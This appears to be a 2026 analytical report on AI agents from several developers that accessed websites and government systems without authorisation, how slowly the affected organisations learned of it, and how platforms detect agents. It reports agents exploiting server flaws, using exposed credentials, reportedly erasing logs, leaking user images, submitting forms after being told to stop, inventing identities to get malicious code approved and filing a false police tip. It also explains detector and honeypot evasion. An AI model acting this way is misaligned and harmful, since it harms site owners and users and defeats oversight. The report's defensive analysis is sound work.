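None of these attempts appears to have given the agents private information. The agents seem to have been doing ordinary research tasks and to have started probing for weaknesses when they could not get the data in the normal way. That makes these cases more relevant to other websites than the July intrusion, in which OpenAI had told the agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

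The Education Department requests are hard to attribute without something like DseWiki's visitor log. They match a question about school counsellors and bullying in DeepSearchQA, a set of web-search problems that Google has published. Any developer could have given its agents that question, so the match is weak evidence of whose agents they were. The "oai" tag suggests OpenAI, but anyone could have typed it. According to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026), OpenAI was still investigating this case when it confirmed others.

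The cases OpenAI confirmed involved the SEC and the Department of Commerce. It said its agents had taken public information from two SEC websites and data from the Census Bureau, without logging in to SEC accounts or changing anything there. It has also acknowledged that one of its agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

### What a search of public traces misses

Outsiders cannot easily check the claim that the agents saw only public information. urlquery.net allows private scans, and an agent that succeeded by another route would have left no trace on the site. The public records may therefore contain many failed attempts and few successful ones.

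Some agents may also have removed evidence. Asymmetric Security, which investigated for 48 hours, said on 1 October that OpenAI's agents had probed 55 further websites and tried to erase records or make them inaccessible. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) reports the firm's view that this makes it harder to rule out that the agents accessed sensitive data. Two days is a short time to attribute activity on 55 sites, so that number needs checking, but missing records would weaken any conclusion that nothing serious happened.

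The way people searched also affected what they found. Von Arx's team looked for old software that accepts edits in an unusual way, and many of the volunteers then searched for text matching the edits on DseWiki. Searching this way is good for finding more sites used by the same agents, but it would probably miss another company's agents, or agents that stored their messages in private accounts. Nearly all the finds involve OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that other developers' agents behave better.

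Neglected sites are probably over-represented too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* describes several of the sites as essentially abandoned. Agents may have preferred these sites because the old software accepted edits, or because nobody deleted the messages. But the same messages would have been harder to find on a busy wiki, where editors would have removed them quickly and investigators would have had to pick them out from thousands of ordinary edits. Investigators can't tell from these finds how much of the pattern comes from the agents' choices and how much from the search.

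### Signals that a small site could have used

Unauthorised activity is easier to spot on a dormant site than on a large platform because almost nothing else happens there. DseWiki had 20 edits in a decade, so if it had emailed its moderator about every edit, it would have sent an average of two emails a year until 24 May. It didn't need a behavioural baseline or a carefully chosen threshold, because these alerts would have included very few of the false alarms that overwhelm reviewers on large platforms.

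An email might have saved the moderator up to nine days, but deleting pages by hand would still have been hopeless after 16 June. Automatically locking the wiki after 50 edits in a day would have helped more. At that week's average pace, the agents would have reached the limit in about 40 minutes. They had already made up to 4,000 edits before then, so the lock might well have come earlier. Genuine users would have lost very little, but the agents could have moved to another wiki, since they had already tried several.

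The moderator could also have blocked edits from Azure. This would have affected almost nobody else, because the wiki otherwise received two edits a year. The block would have missed the roughly 250 edits (1.5%) that came from elsewhere, and the agents might have switched addresses. On other sites, DeGraff found edits that had come through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.

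Other sites' records contained different signals. Tens of thousands of requests for one campus news URL should stand out in any count of visits per URL. The Education Department received an average of about 140 requests a minute over the day, which a limit per IP address could have caught if the requests all came through the Portuguese archive. That limit would have blocked the archive, and the department would still have had to ask the archive for its records to learn who was behind the requests.

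All of this depends on somebody setting up the rule. The owner of an abandoned wiki won't do it, but its host might. Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis and provides their software, so a daily edit limit in that software could have protected all six, including any that no longer had a moderator.

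## How long affected organisations waited to find out

A site owner who doesn't notice an agent's activity must wait for someone else to report it. In the cases with public dates, the wait ranged from about two days to more than 13 months. Usually, most of that time passed before the developer knew what its agent had done.

### Delays in the known incidents

The last column of the table shows the number of days from the first unauthorised act to the day the developer told the affected organisation. It gives a range or a maximum where only the month is public. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

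| Incident | First act | First recognised, and by whom | Organisation told | Made public | Days until told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: 19 US visa applications | August 2025 | Late September, Anthropic | 8 October | By 10 October | 403–433 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 on a third party's machine | January | August, Anthropic | Unknown, but by 9 September | 9 September | 182–251 |
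| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company | Unknown, April at the earliest | 24 July, Anthropic | 27 July | 30 July | At most 117 |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Unknown, April at the earliest | After about an hour, PyPI's security systems | 27 July | 30 July | At most 117 |
| Anthropic: internal research model | Unknown, April at the earliest | 24 July, Anthropic | 27 July | 30 July | At most 117 |
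| OpenAI: DseWiki | 24 May | By 2 June, the moderator | Unknown | 4 September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August, OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September | 84 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July intrusion | 10 July | Probably 13 July, Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July | 10 |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, Anthropic | 7 October | 9 October | 81 |
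| OpenAI: New South Wales government | Unknown | Unknown, OpenAI | Around the end of September | By 6 October | Reportedly 2 or fewer |
| Google: three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By October | Unknown |
| Meta: one outside organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |

Hugging Face and DseWiki's moderator noticed the agents' activity themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package about an hour after it appeared. The removal didn't alert Anthropic, which learned of the upload from its own transcripts.

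Anthropic reached only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the activity. At least one of the three incidents should have been easy to notice, because Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic doesn't say whether that company was one of the two it reached first.

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare access and about four more weeks to report it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and nine to report it. The incidents Anthropic found in July had gone undetected for up to 114 days, and it reported them in three. Searching transcripts sooner would therefore have saved more time than sending notices sooner. Notices are easier to speed up, though, because the developer already knows whom to contact.

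OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. This is also a single case, and OpenAI was under a lot of pressure to be quick at the time.

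Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked into an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation, and blamed a misconfiguration, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Without dates for the incident or the notification in either Meta's case or Google's, we can't tell whether these companies notified affected organisations faster or slower than the other two.

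### The Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare case has the best public record of a notification, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on 23 November. The agency Services Australia runs the portal, which publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from the documents.

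OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

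The usual count of 84 days runs from 18 June, the date in California when the agent got in, to 10 September, the date in Australia when OpenAI's email arrived. In Australian time, the agent got in at around 4 or 5am on 19 June and the email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September (still 9 September in California). The wait was therefore about 83 days, or 84 until somebody at Services Australia read the email.

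Accounts of when OpenAI learned of the access also differ. OpenAI has said it found the activity in mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), while The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives only August. The released documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. All three are compatible, and 12 August is the best date to use, but it is the latest possible one, and somebody at OpenAI may have seen the transcript earlier.

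Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That was a reasonable aim, since a vague or mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. But the most useful fact in the five paragraphs OpenAI sent after four weeks was that the reporting page would run a stranger's instructions. Services Australia needed that fact to fix the vulnerability, which anyone else could have exploited in the meantime.

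OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and they opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began validating the flaw after the weekend, confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September and took the portal offline at 6pm that day. The portal had stayed open for 88 days after the break-in, including about five days after the email arrived. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office heard of it only on 19 September.

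A phone call to somebody senior would probably have saved a few days. Kwon said staff looked for technical contacts because they thought of the matter as technical. They had some reason to choose an inbox for tip-offs, since outside researchers normally report flaws there, but those researchers don't usually have to report that they have already broken in.

Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks were clearly refusing the agent at the time, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A platform can look for a series of refused requests followed by a successful one, but public websites refuse badly formed requests all the time. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus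 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal. Documents released later describe a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Two weeks after the email, the government still didn't seem to know everything the agents had tried.

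### Why India's organisations missed the agents

CERT-In, India's national agency for computer security incidents, issued an advisory titled "AI Agents as Attack Vectors" on 15 October. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that AI developers had told CERT-In their agents had reached live systems at several Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The agents read business records, including personal data, using credentials they found in places such as application settings and public code repositories.

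None of the affected organisations had detected the unauthorised activity. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* (2026) reports that every case came to light only when the developer disclosed it after an internal review. Yash Kadakia, who runs an AI security consultancy, called this the advisory's "most damning line" in The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems*.

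The failure of every organisation to notice the agents is more damning the more organisations there were, and that number isn't public. If there were five and each had a 45% chance of noticing, all five would still miss the agents about one time in 20. With 20 organisations, a 14% chance of noticing would give the same odds. The result is compatible with fairly good monitoring if only a handful of organisations were affected, but with 20 it would mean that monitoring hardly ever works. Both calculations treat the organisations as independent, which overstates the evidence against their monitoring if several of them used the same product.

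The agents also recovered the same exposed credentials more than once and used them in separate operations. At least some organisations therefore had more than one chance to notice, and left the credentials working between operations.

Sandeep Shukla, director of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told The Indian Express that the lesson is about organisations failing to do their job, not about AI tools leaving their sandboxes. He is right about how the agents got in, since leaving a key in public code is an old and avoidable mistake. His criticism is less fair on detection, because the agents had valid keys, and it places rather little responsibility on the agents' developers.

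CERT-In found a second group of cases through its own searches for threats. Criminals were using freely available AI tools to attack Indian companies for money, and the time from first access to final damage had fallen from days to a few hours. Victims who fixed only some of their weaknesses were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. No developer was going to notify these victims, and a warning weeks later would have come too late to help them.

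CERT-In recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days. That would have been long enough for Services Australia, which checked its logs in September to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI said it had, but too short for the visa applications of August 2025 or for Anthropic's January incident, which Anthropic found at least 182 days later. An organisation that kept logs for only the recommended minimum could have deleted them before the notice arrived, and would then have had to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

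### OpenAI's notices and the users it couldn't tell

OpenAI's list of affected parties grew quickly once it started looking. In late July it said its agents had accessed four accounts at four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Quartz (2026). By mid-September it had identified roughly two dozen incidents, according to a source quoted by Reuters and cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. These figures don't show how fast the misuse grew, because they count different things (accounts, incidents and organisations) and mostly reflect how far the review had got.

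OpenAI told the Australian committee that the review goes back to November 2025, and Information Age reports that it uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs and costs more than $500,000 a day. Press claims of "tens of thousands" of possible breaches should be treated as unconfirmed. A search of that size is likely to flag many transcripts of activity that affected nobody outside OpenAI.

The notices concern what OpenAI calls "misaligned agent activity", a term broad enough to include both a break-in and an unwanted upload. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online* (Pandey, 2026) mentions agents that used the internet, communicated with outside chatbots and accessed public websites during research. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some agents reposted SEC data and read Census Bureau data with keys that were already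 public. The figure of 100 organisations therefore gives little idea of how much harm the agents did.

Agents also sent some of OpenAI's training and evaluation data to outside services. In a post on 25 September, OpenAI said it had found "53 instances" in which agents had put images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. Many headlines reported this as 53 images. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) points out that it could also mean 53 users, some with several images each. OpenAI didn't say whether the images showed real people or when the agents posted them. The hosts had removed most of the images before the announcement.

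The users whose images leaked will probably never hear from OpenAI. The company had removed names and contact details from the images before using them for training. It said in a post, covered in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), that its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images to their owners again. Removing the names presumably reduced the harm, but a photograph can identify somebody without a name. An image host also had little chance of catching the uploads, since such sites normally store strangers' photographs behind unlisted links.

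OpenAI's way of classifying incidents also caused delay. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said on X that it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) largely as a research question and described it in publications such as system cards. It put the activity on DseWiki in that category. A volunteer deleting pages from a wiki is unlikely to read a system card, which is a document about a model. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. If the people who visited DseWiki on 21 June were OpenAI staff, the company knew about the wiki for 75 days before outsiders published their findings.

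### Anthropic's forms on government websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents, some on US federal, state and local government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company described four types of behaviour, including submitting forms the models shouldn't have submitted.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another case in the article, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

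Anthropic didn't name the agencies. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on the opinion site PJ Media, reports that a State Department official separately confirmed that a model had sent 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. The department processed none of them. If the dates are right, this is the longest delay in the table, and probably one of the least harmful. A visa site receives forms from strangers all day, so 19 more would be unlikely to trigger an alert based on volume.

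The false tip to the Philadelphia police was potentially worse. Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across an appeal for information about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

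The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the department's crime centre. The police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay was in detecting the incident, and a faster notice could have shortened the 81 days by at most nine.

The other cases mostly involved data. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. The most obvious break-in was at a university, where Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file it asked for, and used it to read the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and it finished its calculations there.

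The title of Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* overstates most of these cases. Anthropic says they had minimal real-world impact, whereas the White House described "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. The impact was low partly because of the police filter, without which a detective could have spent time on an invented witness.

One of the data cases became public separately in late October. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that Claude got around a paywall in Georgia. According to Anthropic, Claude collected total vote counts for a statistics project and no individual voters' records. Anthropic had told the Georgia secretary of state's office three weeks earlier. Federal officials urged the office to disclose the incident, but it didn't, so the delay between the notice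 and publication was partly the office's choice. The same may be true of other cases in which Anthropic has withheld organisations' names at their request.

### Incidents that never enter the record

Most of these cases are public because a developer searched its own transcripts, so what became known depended largely on what the developer looked for. Anthropic first reviewed its hacking tests, then widened the search to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. It looked for serious incidents before minor ones. In September it reported that it had found nothing else as serious as its four hacking incidents, but this did not rule out the visa forms, the false tip or the break-in at the university.

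A search also misses anything outside the dates it covers. OpenAI's review begins in November 2025, three months after a Claude model sent the first visa applications. If OpenAI's agents were doing similar things that summer, the review would miss them. Senator Blumenthal's office complained in a letter (2026) that OpenAI had allowed outside investigators to see data from only one week of the Hugging Face operation. METR's agreed period was longer than that, but it began eight days after the Medicare break-in.

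These limits mean that the number of known incidents is too low. The record may also overstate how often platforms miss agents. A platform that blocks an agent at the first request usually has no reason to tell anyone, and may record the attempt as ordinary spam or a failed attack. The developer may then overlook the transcript in its own review because nothing came of the attempt. PyPI's security systems and the Philadelphia spam filter both stopped an AI agent, and the public knows this only because Anthropic investigated what its models had been doing.

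The record therefore overrepresents failures of detection, and nobody can say by how much. Developers could help by publishing how many of their agents' unauthorised attempts failed, and how many of those failed because the platform stopped them. They have the transcripts to do this, although the transcripts often don't show whether a person cut the agent off or a server returned an error.

Comparing developers is also risky. Anthropic has more rows in the table than OpenAI, but Anthropic lists its incidents individually, while most of the organisations that OpenAI notified appear only in a total. Google and Meta have one row each, which could mean that their agents caused less trouble, or that the companies have searched fewer transcripts or published less of what they found.

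## Tests of whether a platform can recognise an agent

Controlled tests avoid the gaps in this record because the researchers know which sessions came from agents and can count how many a detector missed. In four tests from 2026, the best detectors recognised almost every session by the agents they were trained on. There is much less evidence about agents they weren't trained on. Even when a detector recognises an agent, the platform still doesn't know whether anybody gave the agent permission to be there.

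### Fingerprints from the network and the browser

Before a website sends a visitor a page, it receives the network address the request came from and a list of the encryption methods the visitor's software supports. The software sends this list when it opens an encrypted connection, and different programs send different lists. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read details such as the screen size, the fonts and the number of processor cores. Together these details form a fingerprint.

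Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much the network address, encrypted connection and browser details each reveal about a visitor. In January and February 2026 they sent six AI agents and several older automation tools to websites they had built, and visited the sites themselves for comparison. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to name the tool behind each visit. It was right 60% of the time using only the network address and its provider, 45% using only the encrypted connection, 93% using only browser details and 99% using everything.

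Many of the mistakes involved agents that ran on the user's own computer. These agents share the user's IP address and often open connections exactly as the user's browser does. Agents that ran on a company's servers were much easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, was the only tool with a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, and it always reported 13 processor cores.

The 99% figure is probably too optimistic for a real platform, because all the human visits came from two Linux computers. A platform's visitors use thousands of combinations of hardware and software, and some of those will look like an agent's. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), students used their own computers, and browser details were less reliable. Three of the seven agents tested (OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use) had identical fingerprints when they ran on the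 same Mac, so the fingerprint mostly identified the computer.

Both teams also tried protections that websites already use. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, the open-source agent OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome with the Sonnet 4.5 model both got past all of them, including two CAPTCHA systems and the free tools of Cloudflare, a security company that serves more than a fifth of websites. Even simple download scripts got past Cloudflare's basic bot filter. The researchers attribute this to the good reputation of their university's IP addresses.

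Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed every task. The controls blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and so probably identified itself. Neither team tested Cloudflare's paid products.

### Mouse movements, typing and timing

A visitor's behaviour on the page reveals more than the browser does. Wang and colleagues ran each agent 1,000 times on imitation websites for booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks. The students' mouse pointers travelled across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to each click target. Several agents pasted their text in one go. Those that typed averaged less than 10 milliseconds between keys, far faster than any student. ChatGPT Agent sometimes identified itself as running on a Mac but pasted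 with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

A classifier that used only behaviour had an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means that it labelled every session correctly. One that used only browser details scored 0.82, and one that used both made no mistakes.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, got a similar result with six agents, 30 people and three traditional crawlers, which follow links and download pages. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked almost the same at the network level, and a classifier using only the encrypted connection never identified Gemini correctly. The way they moved the mouse and pressed keys was enough to tell these three agents apart.

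The timing of requests is a weaker signal. In the same study, it identified 86% of visitors correctly over a whole session, but it classified people poorly and was nearly useless when only a few requests were available. An agent tends to pause while its model decides what to do and then act in a burst. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) designed four measures of this rhythm. They could remove all four and still detect every agent, because the mouse and click data were enough to identify them.

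The evidence on navigation paths is limited. Kang and colleagues told their agents and participants which seven pages to visit and in what order, so the test shows little about how an agent navigates a site on its own. Even so, four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and only two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel. These differences are specific to those agents and that test site, so a platform would have to find the ones that occur on its own site.

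To interrupt an agent, a platform also has to recognise it quickly. Wang and colleagues' detector, which used behaviour and browser details, stopped improving after about a minute. The version that used only behaviour took about three minutes, by which time most of the agents had finished. Kang and colleagues' detector scored just over 0.6 after three requests. A minute is fast enough to stop many purchases, but an agent with a stolen token can fetch a file in a single request.

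All four teams tested agents that used a browser, whereas most of the activity in the July intrusion at Hugging Face came from scripts, commands and API requests. Such traffic has no mouse movements or keystrokes, so a platform can examine only the network address, the encrypted connection, the request headers and the timing, which were the weaker signals in these tests.

### Agents the detector has not seen

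Choudhary and colleagues came closest to testing an unfamiliar agent. They trained four detectors to separate people from ordinary bots, then gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a common automation tool. Three of the detectors classified 30%, 35% and 39% of those sessions as human. The fourth identified every session as automated, but the researchers consider this result brittle because the detector relied on coincidental details, such as missing scroll events.

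When the team added a third category for agents, the misses disappeared. The paper attributes this to the new category, but the new detectors had also trained on sessions by the same agent. The paper notes that a two-category detector would also have caught the agents if its training data had labelled them as bots. A detector therefore needs examples of the agents it is meant to detect, and a platform won't have examples of an agent released last week.

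The table compares the best detector from each study. The fourth column gives the highest plausible false-positive rate, at which the detector would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on the people in the test.

| Study | Agents and human comparison | Errors by the best detector | False-positive rate the test can't rule out | Tried on agents it hadn't trained on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
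| Wang and colleagues | 7 agents; 56 students | None | About 3% | No, only on new tasks |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents; 30 people | None | About 10% | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude only; recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs | No agents missed, no people flagged as agents | About 2% | No, but detectors without agent examples missed 0–39% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents; the researchers on two computers | 0.7% of visits | Too few computers to say | No |

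A detector that makes no errors on 30 people could still wrongly flag one person in ten. Showing that it wrongly flags no more than one person in 10,000 would require about 30,000 human sessions without an error. The true rates may also be worse than those in the table, because each student contributed several sessions and the people in the study by Kang and colleagues all used the researchers' laptop. Choudhary and colleagues took their human recordings and their agent data from different collection systems, so the detector could partly have learned to tell the two systems apart.

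The share of agents a detector catches means little on its own. In one of their results, a detector that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught every agent because it labelled every visitor an agent.

Even familiar agents are harder to recognise when they perform new tasks. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. When it used only behaviour, its score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser details raised the score above 0.93, but the agents used the same few computers in training and testing, which made them easier to recognise than they would be on a real platform.

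Detectors will also face agents that try to hide. Choudhary and colleagues disguised 1,274 sessions in various ways, including by replaying recordings of real people's mouse movements, and their detector caught them all. It picked up traces of the automation tool, which doesn't produce the continuous stream of small signals that a physical mouse does. They expect that agents which control the computer by another route would probably escape detection. Trying to hide can also make an agent easier to detect. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the "stealth" modes of two agents failed a check that the ordinary versions passed. One had changed some of its browser details so that they no longer matched the rest, and the other connected from addresses with a bad reputation.

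A high false-positive rate is less of a problem when detecting agents than when detecting misuse, because agent sessions are far more common than unauthorised ones. If 5% of sessions belonged to agents, and a detector caught them all but also flagged 1% of human sessions, about 84% of the sessions it flagged would belong to agents. But most of those agents would be carrying out tasks for customers.

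### Hidden text that only a model would act on

A platform can also recognise an agent by planting instructions that a language model will obey and other visitors will ignore. Reworr and Volkov (2024) tested this in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, for Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. They planted such instructions in a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable server that attracts attackers so that its owner can watch them. An ordinary attack script would ignore the instructions. A person could follow them but would probably be slower than a model, so the researchers also measured how quickly the attacker responded.

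In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in and found eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. That count was an early warning and is now badly out of date, since the attacker in the PaperCut campaign alone used hundreds of agents. It was also uncertain at the time, because the method counts only agents that follow the hidden instruction and could have missed others. Nobody could check who was behind the eight, either.

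Later systems mostly try to sabotage the agent or keep it busy once it has arrived. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model and surrounding software behind an attack, describes several. Mantis, from the same period as Palisade's honeypot, uses hidden text to make an attacking agent sabotage itself. AgentSnare adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap gives it a series of fake responses that build on one another. Both are designed to keep the agent busy in the decoy, and neither identifies the agent's model.

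Some systems go further and run code on the attacker's machine. This could reveal more about the attacker, but the machine may belong to another victim. If Hugging Face had counterattacked in July, for example, it would have hit the Modal customer whose application the agents were using.

Attackers' agents can also learn to avoid decoys. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes Beekeeper, which uses a language model to judge how realistic a honeypot is, and concludes that attackers' models could recognise honeypots automatically. According to *Say Shibboleth*, one group has already let attacking agents skip servers they suspected were honeypots. Hidden instructions may also become less effective because developers want their models to ignore commands planted in web pages, which criminals use against users. Hidden instructions won't reveal a model that has learned to ignore them.

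A honeypot has no legitimate visitors, so its owner can treat any agent that visits as suspicious. If a shop's website used the same hidden text to detect agents, it would also catch customers' assistants and might interfere with their tasks.

### The AI Security Institute's runs on the live internet

Recognising an agent would have been of limited use against the unsanctioned actions the UK AI Security Institute saw in the tests mentioned earlier. The institute gave agents from OpenAI and Anthropic a fictional cybersecurity scenario and access to the real internet. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 19 such actions across 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

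In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to get somebody to approve it. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* makes clear that the targets were real people. Stanciuc reports that the tests did no real-world harm, so the attempt apparently failed.

A code host might have noticed that a program was creating the accounts. But many legitimate developers now have agents write and submit code, and the submission would have looked much like theirs. The important check was the reviewer who had to decide whether to accept the code, because someone who reads code carefully can reject it without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it.

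The 16% figure is the number of actions divided by the number of runs. A single run may have produced several of the actions, so the share of runs with a problem could be much lower. The figure also can't be applied to agent sessions in general. The institute was looking for dangerous behaviour, and a hacking scenario is more likely to produce it than booking a flight is. Deployed products may have safeguards that the tested agents lacked, and many give an agent less freedom on the internet. The difference between 17 and two is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs each model had.

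The runs show that agents will sometimes deceive strangers when they have a difficult goal and free access to the internet. Measuring how often this happens in ordinary use would require the developers' records of that use.

### Banks and their customers' agents

Banks already encounter agents whose permission is unclear. In October 2026, Mother Jones summarised reports by Axios and the Financial Times that leading US banks had found unapproved AI agents working inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given an AI assistant permission and login details, in many cases through Plaid, a service that connects bank accounts to other apps. Banks' guidelines generally require people to log in to their own accounts, so these agents had the customer's permission but not the bank's. Some also acted outside the customer's instructions.

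An unnamed senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart, and to tell an agent a customer has authorised from one that has gone rogue. This is a single person's account, but it is what one would expect given how these agents log in.

Better fingerprinting would help a platform recognise an agent. It might show, for example, that a session belongs to Meta's assistant Muse. It would do little to show whether the customer authorised the agent's actions. If a customer asks an assistant to pay one bill and it pays two, both payments come from the same session and have the same fingerprint. They differ only in whether the customer asked for them, and the bank hasn't seen the customer's instructions.

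*Known By Their Actions* (2026) tries to identify which language model is controlling a browser when all the agents use the same software. Identifying the model correctly would not show who was running it, because millions of people use the popular models, and a criminal with a stolen password could use the same assistant as the customer.

JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have responded by restricting automated agents, according to the same reports, and many banks allow only certain AI tools to read account information. An agent with read-only access can't make payments, so the bank doesn't have to judge whether the customer wanted one. The agent could still send the customer's bank statements to the wrong place.

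### How an agent can sign its requests

An agent's operator can spare the platform some of this guesswork by identifying the agent. Names are easy to fake, so signed agent traffic carries a cryptographic signature, which is very hard to forge. It uses HTTP message signatures, a general standard from 2024 for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth is an emerging mechanism that applies the standard to bots and agents. It works roughly like this:

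1. The operator creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address that it controls.
2. When the agent sends a request, the operator's software selects the parts to sign, such as the name of the website. It adds the current time, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The software signs this text with the private key. It puts the signature in the request's headers, along with a list of the signed parts and the address where the website can find the public key.
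4. The website gets the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it has received, and checks the signature. If anybody has changed a signed part, the check fails.
5. If the check succeeds, the website knows whose key signed the request and can decide whether to admit the agent, limit it or block it.

Signing the website's name stops a dishonest site from reusing the signature on another site. The expiry time limits how long a stolen signature works on the original site.

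Support for Web Bot Auth is more common among security companies than among agents. Wang and colleagues report that many bot-detection providers now include it, including DataDome and HUMAN, and Cloudflare has a programme for signed agents. Fayolle and colleagues found signature headers on requests from ChatGPT Agent, but Atlas, Browser Use, Comet (a browser from the AI search company Perplexity) and Skyvern did not take part when Wang and colleagues checked. This may be partly because several of them can run on the user's own computer, where a private key is harder to protect than on a company's servers because the user could copy it.

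A signature also has no effect unless the website acts on it. ChatGPT Agent is one of the easiest agents to identify, but it completed its tasks in both studies with Cloudflare's free blocking tools switched on.

Signing is voluntary, and an operator can choose which requests to sign. Criminals won't sign theirs, and honest operators may stop signing if websites mostly use signatures to block agents, because an agent that looks like a person will then get better treatment than one that identifies itself. Websites could avoid this by offering benefits for signed requests, such as higher rate limits or fewer CAPTCHAs.

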